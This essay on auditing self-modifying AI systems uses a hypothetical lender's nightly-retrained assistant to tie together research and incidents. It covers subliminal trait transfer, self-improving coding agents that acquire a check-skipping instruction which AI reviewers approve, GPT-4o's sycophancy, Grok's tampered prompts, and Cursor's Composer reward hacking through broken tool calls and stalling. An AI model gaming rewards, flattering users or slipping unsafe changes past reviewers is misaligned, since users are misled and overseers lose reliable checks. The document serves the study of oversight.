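A reviewer who knew only the student's lineage, meaning the chain of models and datasets it came from, would therefore have had a better warning than one who had read every number in the data. Reading the data would not reveal that they came from a model with the same origin as the student, or that somebody had instructed that model to love wolves. If the lineage record showed both facts, the reviewer would have known to ask the student about wolves.

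An investigator who knew which teacher model a student model had learned from still would not know exactly which preferences to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that training could also strengthen preferences similar to the teacher's. Sometimes the student picked up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own, so someone who tested only for the teacher's preference might miss the larger change.

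The training method also affects whether anything transfers. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

W₀ is a table of original weights, *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables that training adjusts, and α sets the strength of the addition. The *rank*, *r*, limits how complicated the addition can be. In one setting, 9% of a Qwen student's answers mentioned wolves before training. After training, the share was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a small addition.

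The wording of the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, made an even greater difference. Students trained at rank 8 under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98% of answers when tested with the same prompt. When the test prompt called the model Qwen instead, the figure was 0.9%, so an evaluator who used that prompt would have concluded that the training had no effect.

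Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile and unstable channel for passing on behaviour for these reasons. But the original experiments found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the same limits apply. LoRA is also very common, and a firm that fine-tunes a model cheaply every night would quite likely use it.

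Software can sometimes detect trait transfer that a human reader can't. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning in eight new training tasks, including summarising text, and presents a method that can identify and block the transfer without making the model worse at the task. The transfer was erratic in summarisation, where a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time but a preference for giraffes never did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without using the training data. This method requires the original model and the update, so the lender would have to keep both, not just their digests.

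### A teacher that trains itself

The mortgage assistant writes its own training pairs, so its teacher and student always share an origin. This mostly makes no difference, because version 41 starts as a copy of version 40 and already behaves the same way. The danger is greater when something temporary affects the assistant while it writes the pairs.

A sales manager might add a line to the assistant's prompt for one month, telling it to favour larger loans. Each night, the assistant would write training pairs under that instruction and train on them. At the end of the month, the manager might delete the line and assume the preference had gone, although training may have moved it into the weights. This could happen even if the pairs were accurate answers about repayment dates and never mentioned loan size. The dated history of the prompt would then be the best clue that the model had changed.

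Similarly, if the lender restored version 40 after the complaint but reused training pairs written by later versions, it might bring the fault back. Both examples extend the findings beyond the experiments, in which people gave a model an obvious preference and then looked for it. They are still good reasons to record which version wrote each pair and under what instructions.

### An inherited instruction in plain text

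Pu and colleagues describe an inherited instruction to skip a website's certificate check. The instruction was readable text rather than a change in weights. It came from an experiment in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave flawed practice tasks to three self-modifying coding agents: Hyperagents, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Each agent practised on five programming tasks, revised itself based on the results, and repeated this for several generations. In the flawed set of tasks, the agents' code could pass only by skipping the certificate check. The clean set was the same except that the test servers had valid certificates. Roesner and Kohno then gave the resulting agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each.

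In all five runs of Hyperagents and SICA with the flawed tasks, the final agent skipped the check in 30 of 30 solutions, while in the four runs with clean tasks it never skipped it. The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to corrupt. Roesner and Kohno succeeded in corrupting it only after changing one of its internal prompts, and only with one of the three language models they tried.

An investigator can learn much more from a trace of these changes than from a record of new weights. She can find the line that turns off the check and see that it entered in the third generation of one Hyperagents run and the second generation of another. She can read the practice results that led to it, list every later version that inherited it, delete it and rerun the tasks. Roesner and Kohno think ordinary code review would easily have caught this particular flaw.

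SICA has a committee of three AI reviewers that examines every proposed change, and the committee let the instruction through. In one run, the part of SICA that writes the changes had described the behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a more cautious version. The committee's only feedback was to simplify the wording, and the dangerous instruction stayed. If a company deployed such an agent, that exchange would be important evidence because it would show that a warning was recorded before anyone was harmed.

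Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer specifically instructed to veto security problems. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the change because it concluded that the agent would skip the check only in test environments. Half of the agent's solutions to ordinary tasks were then insecure. In the next generation, the reviewer required a safer version, and all the solutions were secure.

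The agents did not always do what their instructions and tools suggested. A reviewer who took the text at face value would have underestimated the risk in SICA and overestimated the risk from a tool in the Darwin Gödel Machine. One instruction in SICA called for a way to turn off the check "when needed", but the agent turned it off in every ordinary task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent with the model gpt-oss-120b built a tool that produced insecure code by default but never used it, and all 30 of its solutions were safe.

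The trace also helps with repairs, because someone has to know what the flaw is to design tasks that penalise it. The flaw survived clean practice tasks in all three agents, and a general security test to which Roesner and Kohno had added a certificate task. Tasks that penalised the flaw removed the instruction from Hyperagents but left a milder version in SICA. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they only reduced the insecure solutions to 8 of 30, and the old tool remained beside a new, safe one.

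### What an archive of ancestors let researchers find

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an unusually full record of its own history. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), it starts with one coding agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent analyses its own test logs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with a link to its parent. The agents' underlying language model stays fixed, so every change is to code or prompts.

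After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. Zhang and colleagues used the archive to trace this improvement. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their parents, and a record of only the winning versions could have hidden how useful those two were. The researchers could also identify the agents whose changes many later versions built on, including one with a tool for replacing an exact passage of text instead of a whole file. They traced the false success on hallucinated tool use to a specific change in the code.

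Several agents tried to add finer editing tools, and their scores differed greatly depending on how they did it. A reviewer who read only the description of the change could not have known beforehand which would work. Zhang and colleagues had to rerun the system without self-modification or without the archive to show that both contributed to the improvement. The archive also omits agents that failed to run or lost the ability to edit code, so it would be a poor guide to how often changes go badly wrong.

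An archive of weights would be harder to read but still useful. If the lender kept every version of the assistant, an investigator could put the customer's question to version 20, then to version 10 or 30 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. She would find the first faulty version among 41 in about six rounds if the fault persisted once it appeared. If it came and went, she would have to test every version. Finding the responsible pairs from that night would take further retraining experiments, or methods that attribute behaviour to single training examples.

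### Which entries would help on night 41

Reading the 200 pairs is most useful to the lender's reviewer for catching obviously bad material. If she finds careless advice about overdrafts, she should refuse the update even without proof that it would affect mortgages. If the pairs look fine, she has learned much less, because a problem could be in an earlier night's data or in something no reader would notice.

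The source of the data is a good warning in the experiments on number lists, but at the lender it would be the same every night, so an entry showing that the assistant wrote its own pairs can't distinguish night 41 from the forty nights before it. The entry would become informative if the source changed, for example if the lender began using pairs from another branch's assistant or from a version it had withdrawn.

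Changes in context are probably the best guide to which nights to examine. Changes such as a new system prompt, a different kind of customer request or a new training setting are easy to record and rare enough to investigate. They also help reviewers decide what to ask the model. If the sales manager's instruction was in force on night 41, the reviewer should test the assistant on loan sizes with and without that instruction.

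The order of updates determines how far back she has to look. Ten thousand good examples did not reliably undo the effects of training on insecure code, so she can't assume that a clean batch on night 41 cancels a bad one on night 12. She would need to keep a list of past problems, with test questions for each, and repeat those tests on every new version.

Even with all these entries, the lender's reviewer would know where to look but not what she would find. Researchers discovered the harmful answers, the fondness for wolves and the missing certificate checks by testing the models, usually after planting the cause themselves. She would have to choose her tests before the branches opened, without knowing the cause in advance.

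## Studies of how people use records, explanations and review

There seems to be no published field study of people overseeing a self-modifying model through its update records. Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how people use audit trails, but the evidence that applies to the lender's compliance officer, who has twenty minutes per update, is so far indirect. It comes from studies in which people played a game with a changing AI partner, judged a model's predictions, answered questions about dataset documentation or reviewed code. None of the participants oversaw a model that changed its own weights.

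### When a better system makes its users worse

An update can make an AI system more accurate and still make its users perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a game in which online workers labeled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI partner. Workers could accept the AI's answer for each object or have the game compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing.

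Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its answers would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares. They could not learn to label the objects on their own, because the game assigned the true labels at random.

Halfway through the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, its errors kept the same pattern, while for another they were limited to part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares only. The last group's Marvin was equally accurate but made errors in new places, and these workers did worse than people whose Marvin had never improved. Their performance stabilized again as they learned the new pattern. According to Hatherley, teams in this research eventually returned to their performance before the update.

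The workers saw their score after every object, so they relearned fairly quickly. The lender's staff had to wait months for the complaint about version 41, so they would have had far less feedback to learn from.

The experiment compared kinds of update, not ways of telling people about them, so it doesn't show that a record would have helped. A record that gave only the rise in accuracy would not have shown workers where Marvin had begun to fail.

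Ordinary retraining can cause the same problem. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict credit risk from 200 examples, then trained a new version on 5,000. The new version performed better overall, but its compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that it kept, was only 66%. When they predicted deaths in hospital instead, the figure was 40%. To reduce these new errors, they changed what training tries to minimise:

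L_c = L + λD.

*L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of the extra penalty. At first, raising λ preserved more of the old correct answers with little drop in accuracy, but beyond a certain point the drop grew. The lender could try something similar with its nightly training if it had a set of mortgage questions with agreed answers.

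### Transparency and documentation

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing people how a model works helps them catch its mistakes. They ran a series of preregistered, randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models all made the same predictions and differed only in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see their workings.

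People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Participants who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting a sizeable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

These experiments suggest that people can be able to predict what a system will do without being able to correct its mistakes. An officer who read all 200 question-and-answer pairs might get a good sense of how the assistant talks to customers and still miss the answer that matters. The comparison is loose, since a model with a few visible inputs is far simpler than a language model, but the lender's file would, if anything, contain more to take in.

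Specialists have trouble with explanations too. O'Shaughnessy describes research on data scientists, who typically run several explanation methods on the same model. When the methods disagree, the data scientists have no reliable way to choose and tend to favour, among other things, a method that fits their intuition. Adding more explanations to the lender's file might therefore make the officer more confident without making her more accurate.

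Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, observed that nobody yet knew how engineers would use the aids that researchers had designed to address ethical concerns in training data and models. Boyd studied ethical sensitivity, an engineer's tendency to notice, analyse and act on the parts of her work that affect society. An engineer may have one of these abilities without the others. A data entry might lead the officer to notice that the assistant wrote its own training pairs, but she would still need to work out the possible consequences and have the authority to stop the update.

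*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* responds to a lack of research on whether documentation suits the people who write and read it. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from a datasheet, a standard form for describing a dataset. Interviews on this scale can show why people find a form hard to use, but not how often a completed form prevents harm.

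### What approvals mean when output doubles

Having someone sign every update depends on reviewers being able to keep up. The experience of software companies is a test of whether they can, because AI tools have sharply increased the amount of code that needs approval.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company and 196,212 *pull requests* from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a target of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month.

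Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. AI use may not explain the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times, and they caution that developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

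The number of pull requests mattered more to reviewers than what caused it. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The table shows approximately what happened to every 100 pull requests.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 21 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 47 |
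| No person reviewed it | 11 | 32 |

AI reviewers filled much of the gap. The share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. The median human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment about doubled.

An approval without comments does not show whether the reviewer was careful. She may have had nothing to add to a short, correct change, or she may have discussed it with the author in person, but the log entry would be the same if she had read none of it. As reviewers get busier, an approval probably becomes weaker evidence that someone examined the change.

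Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a related pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Among changes with no detectable AI use, the share that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%, so an auditor who only counted those reviews would have seen no decline. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46% of the earlier rate, and on changes with detectable AI use they fell to 36% of that rate.

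Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, since wordier code lowers the figure even if people read just as carefully. Bodkin and colleagues also looked at 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. The share of these changes reviewed by humans fell from about half to under 30%, though it fell less steeply among projects that stayed active throughout.

Other studies suggest that reviewers do scrutinise AI-written code once they start reviewing it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it studied drew more comments on average than those written by people, although agents' changes also merged faster. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took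 about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

Review may not go to the changes that most need it. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For changes that people wrote without AI, the pattern was reversed. The lightest checks therefore went to people who were probably least familiar with the code and were using a tool that made their contributions look competent.

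### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were *reverts* (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. It should have risen if hasty approvals had let through a lot of bad code. The share of pull requests that merged stayed fairly stable, falling from 91% to 85%.

He and colleagues also looked for less obvious repairs. In the week after an AI-written change merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests the developer was busier rather than cleaning up mistakes. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and He and colleagues don't claim it shows more.

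The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the people or programs deciding what to merge have become more lenient. The revert rate is also flawed, because it reflects a fault only if someone notices it, connects it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. People may notice fewer faults when fewer of them read the code.

The number of mistakes can also grow while the rate stays stable or falls. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold, so the rate fell even though people were undoing more changes. These measures also don't capture service failures, defects that nobody reverted, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

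The lender would probably learn even less from revert rates. Faulty code often crashes or fails a test, whereas the update on night 41 produced fluent advice that a customer accepted. The lender's revert rate would have been zero the next morning and still zero when she complained a hundred updates later. By then the update would also be harder to undo, because engineers can often remove one code change and keep the later ones, but restoring version 40 would discard everything the assistant had learned since.

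### Code written by AI at an AI company

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Some of this code presumably helps to build later versions of Claude, so Anthropic's use of AI-written code is closer to self-modification than an ordinary software company's, though people still supervise the work.

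The figure comes from the company and measures who wrote the code, not how much of it people read. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. They also discuss the company's statement that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. In that category, a person supervises the work, corrects its course and approves the results. They point out that the definition does not require this person to understand what they approve.

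Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that review requires. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, with no significant gain in efficiency on average. If nobody at the lender still writes training pairs, its engineers may gradually get worse at judging the pairs the assistant writes.

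### Explanations and blame

An explanation can influence whom people blame after harm has occurred. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that systems that explain their decisions afterwards may draw blame away from their designers. They base this argument on philosophical and psychological theories of blame and on earlier studies, not on a new experiment.

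People judge others partly by their reasons for acting. When a system offers reasons, it can look as if it acted on them, so people may treat its decision as intentional. The system may also seem more capable, and people tend to blame those they think could have prevented a harm. In the studies that Lima and colleagues cite, participants blamed algorithms for life-and-death choices, and blamed AI systems about as much as human judges for bail decisions. These results show that people blame machines, whether or not the machines give explanations, but the claim that an explanation increases the blame is an inference.

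Blame may also shift to the person affected by the decision. Some explanations tell an applicant what she could have changed to get a different result, which can make it seem that she controlled the outcome. Lima and colleagues think this control is often illusory. An applicant refused a loan for having too little collateral gains nothing useful from being told so. They also warn that companies can choose to show people explanations that make the company look less responsible. Employees who use a system are also exposed to blame, for the reason Elish gave in describing the moral crumple zone.

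At the lender, the assistant might tell the customer that it recommended the mortgage because she had described her income as stable. Even if that explanation were accurate, it would make the harm sound like her fault, when she could not have known about the update on night 41.

An update record could counteract this by naming the people who chose the training routine and the tests. But the lender's entries list the assistant as the author of the 200 pairs and a test suite as the approver, so a reader might conclude that software had done everything. Lima and colleagues recommend that explanations avoid presenting an algorithm as an agent, and that designers test explanations on the people they will affect. The lender could apply this advice to its log by naming, in every nightly entry, the manager who authorised the routine. An experiment could easily test whether readers would then place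 the blame differently.

### When a signature is evidence of judgement

A signature is evidence of judgement if the reviewer would probably have withheld it from a worse update. Suppose that one update in twenty is harmful. If one officer signs all the good updates and 95% of the harmful ones, an update she has signed still has a 4.8% chance of being harmful, barely below the initial 5%. If another officer rejects 5% of the good updates but signs only 20% of the harmful ones, an update she has signed has a 1.1% chance of being harmful. Both officers would sign most updates, so their log entries would usually be identical.

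The lender could tell the two officers apart by planting bad updates and seeing how they respond. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar test, proposed by Chan and colleagues, of whether a company's oversight would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage its research. The lender's engineers could occasionally send the officer an update with a known fault, on a copy of the assistant that customers cannot reach. If she refused most of these updates, the lender could give her other signatures some weight. The test would overstate her ability to catch faults if the planted ones were easier to spot than real ones.

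The reviewer is more likely to catch a fault if her file is short enough to absorb and, as Bansal's experiment suggests, shows which customers would now get worse advice. The log should also record how many other updates she reviewed that day and any question or objection she raised. A specific objection is better evidence than a tick that she read the file, but if a lender required a comment every night, the comments would soon become nearly identical.

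It may help if the reviewer knows she will have to answer for the decision. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who saw themselves as accountable checked more and deferred less to automation. That supports putting her name in the log, but someone with twenty minutes and a full queue has little time to check more. She also needs to be independent of the people whose work she reviews. O'Shaughnessy, drawing on work by Metcalf and others, notes that accountability is weak when a developer supplies the information, judges it and decides what happens next. Much the same objection applies to a signature from an officer who reports to the sales director.

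Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit* to check understanding directly. Independent auditors pick a piece of work and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The auditors look for evidence that somebody understood the work when it was approved, not just by the time of the audit. If nobody did, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until it has fixed the problem.

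Auditors would not have to examine every approval. If the officer had failed to understand a share *f* of the updates she signed, and those failures were independent of one another, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits would expose at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 comprehension audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 5%, it would take 90 audits. No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature.

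The rules also leave out much of what matters at the lender. Auditors would expect a thorough understanding of the system's design, its software and the process behind a change, and good familiarity with the test results. They would not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the field as a whole cannot. The officer could therefore pass the audit by describing the nightly routine, the 200 pairs and the test scores, without knowing that version 41 had begun to recommend unsuitable mortgages.

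## What records showed when deployed systems changed for the worse

A comprehension audit would check whether anyone understood an update before it did harm. After a released system has visibly gone wrong, outsiders can apply a cruder test by asking what changed, how soon the developer noticed, whether the developer could explain the behaviour, who answered for it and what the consequences were. The best-known cases come from Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. People made the changes at OpenAI and xAI, so an investigator could have interviewed them. The lender's mortgage assistant, which retrains itself every night, would be harder to investigate, but few products resemble it yet.

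### How far products update themselves

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) found that, as of December 2025, no AI company had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. Several companies had released memory features, which store information about a user and use it in later conversations. These changes last, but they don't alter the model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't alter them either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that developers reveal little about how often they replace their models, so a user can't be sure that today's model is the same as yesterday's.

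No general-purpose product seems to have done this since. An Anthropic researcher had predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026, but in the middle of that year Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* still placed it in the future. Patel also described the view that it may be unnecessary if a model can take in months of work at once as text. Companies have a commercial reason for caution too. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says that they build trust on static weights because a product that worked yesterday should work today.

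Some narrower products update much more often. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next action. Cursor says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that it trains the model on which suggestions users accept or reject and releases new versions throughout the day. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent. Cursor can produce a new checkpoint, or saved version, of Composer every five hours. That rate would yield about 1,750 versions a year, nearly five times as many as the lender produces.

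Composer is also a small example of a system learning the wrong thing from its users. daily.dev summarises Cursor's report that the model learned to produce broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Engineers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Cursor could explain the behaviour from what it had rewarded, without tracing the cause through the weights. Such an explanation is often enough to act on, because engineers can change the reward.

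The same summary reports modest average gains for Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Even if these company figures are right, someone who saw only the averages might have missed the broken tool calls. If the lender rewarded its assistant for avoiding complaints, the assistant might similarly learn to reassure customers instead of advising them well.

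The lender's assistant is hypothetical but plausible, because other companies can now buy much of the technology such a system needs. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns customers' reactions into training data for specialised models. For example, if a support agent edits a suggested reply, the edit is used as evidence of what the model should have written, and a reopened ticket counts as a bad outcome. The service tests each update against recent traffic before release, and clients choose how continuous the process is. These details come from a press release, which is evidence that the service is on sale but not that it works well.

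*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a November 2026 preprint reporting that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. In eight sessions under the researchers' second protocol, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody appears to have replicated the result independently. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

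### Tay learned from users, or repeated them

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay was supposed to get smarter as more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular users. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. It tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

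The problem was easy to detect because Tay posted in public, but it was harder to explain. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse Tay's commenting skills. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) instead attributes offensive tweets to users writing "repeat after me", after which Tay repeated whatever they had written, something a program can do without learning anything. eWeek describes Tay as first parroting users and later generating offensive conversations of its own, so both explanations may be partly right.

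Microsoft's accountability for Tay's offensive tweets depends partly on how the chatbot came to produce them. If Tay was only repeating users' messages, Microsoft had released a feature with an obvious potential for abuse, and somebody should have tested it. If Tay had learned to produce its own insults, the company could argue more plausibly that nobody had foreseen them. To tell which happened, an investigator would need each offensive tweet, the message that prompted it, and a copy of Tay from before and after the conversations that might have taught it. Microsoft was recording conversations and may have had much of this. The public had the tweets, which are not enough to tell whether Tay had learned the insults, so Tay is weaker evidence about the dangers of learning from users than its reputation suggests.

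*Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologized two days after Tay's launch, writing that the company was "deeply sorry". Lee also admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack", although Microsoft had prepared for many other kinds of abuse. The immediate consequences were public embarrassment and the loss of the chatbot. Newspapers could judge Microsoft's explanation, but they could not make the company produce its records.

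### OpenAI and the update that flattered users

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its failure with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

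The faulty version was therefore available for up to five days in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That is still shorter than the months that passed before the lender's customer complained. OpenAI knew which update to suspect because it had just released one, and it could reverse that update without discarding a hundred later ones.

OpenAI knew which update had caused the flattery, but not which part of the update was responsible. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, a set of *reward signals* rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. Each signal has a weight that sets how much it counts. The update added a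 signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI tests many changes separately before combining them. Its early assessment was that each had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal rates an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a new signal rates them 0.4 and 0.9. If one change gives the new signal a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer still wins:

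honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

Suppose a second change, also harmless when tested separately, gives another fifth of the weight to a signal with the same preferences. The flattering answer now wins:

honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

flattering: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

A record that two changes each passed their tests would be accurate but wouldn't warn the approver about the effect of combining them. To find the cause afterwards, engineers could retrain the model with different sets of changes. Three changes have eight possible combinations and ten have 1,024, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. OpenAI had far better access to its own data, code and weights than any ombudsman would, yet a week after the release it was still saying only that the changes "may have played a part".

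OpenAI's account of how it approved the GPT-4o update is more useful than its account of what made the model sycophantic. The update had generally done well in the company's standard evaluations. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as the wrong call.

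Because the file for this update includes the testers' objection, a reader can see that somebody sensed a problem and that the people who approved the update gave more weight to the test scores. Without the objection, the file would show only a model that passed its tests. The approval doesn't make those people reckless, since the testers were mainly worried about tone and style and had not specifically flagged sycophancy, but others can judge the decision without understanding the model. The lender's nightly routine produces no such record, because no person tries version 41 and says that something feels wrong.

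OpenAI responded as a company and did not say in its account who had made the final decision. It promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to consider letting volunteers try some updates early. It also admitted that its release notes had too little information, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the company's first statement "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI chose these remedies itself, though lawsuits citing changes to its models came later.

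The GPT-4o case is partly relevant to self-modifying AI because users' ratings helped train the model. But OpenAI's engineers chose to add those ratings, and its managers could wait for test results before releasing an update. A product that retrained itself every five hours might have gone through about twenty versions between the Thursday release and the Monday rollback.

### Grok's unauthorised prompt, and the failure that followed

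On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement the next day, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever changed the prompt had bypassed the company's review process for such changes.

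Few failures of this kind are easier to explain, because the behaviour came from an instruction in plain text and xAI could give the approximate time of the change. xAI disclosed that someone had broken its rules, but it did not publicly say who, or whether that person faced any consequences. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

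Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily disabled the bot's replies, and on 12 July it apologised and published an explanation. It said an update to the code that fed instructions to the bot had restored some old instructions and had been live for 16 hours. The underlying language model had not changed. The old instructions included not being afraid to offend people who were politically correct and matching the tone of the post being answered, so Grok could give an extremist reply to an extremist post.

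xAI said that it had found the responsible lines through experiments, in which it removed instructions and checked how the behaviour changed. That is much cheaper with a few sentences of text than with a new set of weights, and it allowed xAI to give a more definite explanation than OpenAI had. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments on the system as it had been that day, though, so they had to take the company's word for the result.

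Readers of the prompts that xAI had begun publishing in May could see that on 6 July the company added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and removed it two days later. News reports pointed to that line, but xAI later blamed the old instructions that the code update had restored. If xAI was right, the public record of the prompt was accurate but led people towards the wrong cause, because it did not cover everything that affected Grok's answers. Following Azarang's advice to record the whole configuration, including the code that assembles the instructions, would have helped.

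The July failure also shows that a promised remedy may not prevent another failure. A rule against unreviewed prompt changes does not stop a code update from restoring an old prompt, and a monitoring team did not prevent 16 hours of exposure. The company also faced some outside consequences when a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after the bot insulted President Erdoğan. The court acted on the posts themselves and did not need an update record.

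### A change that nobody made

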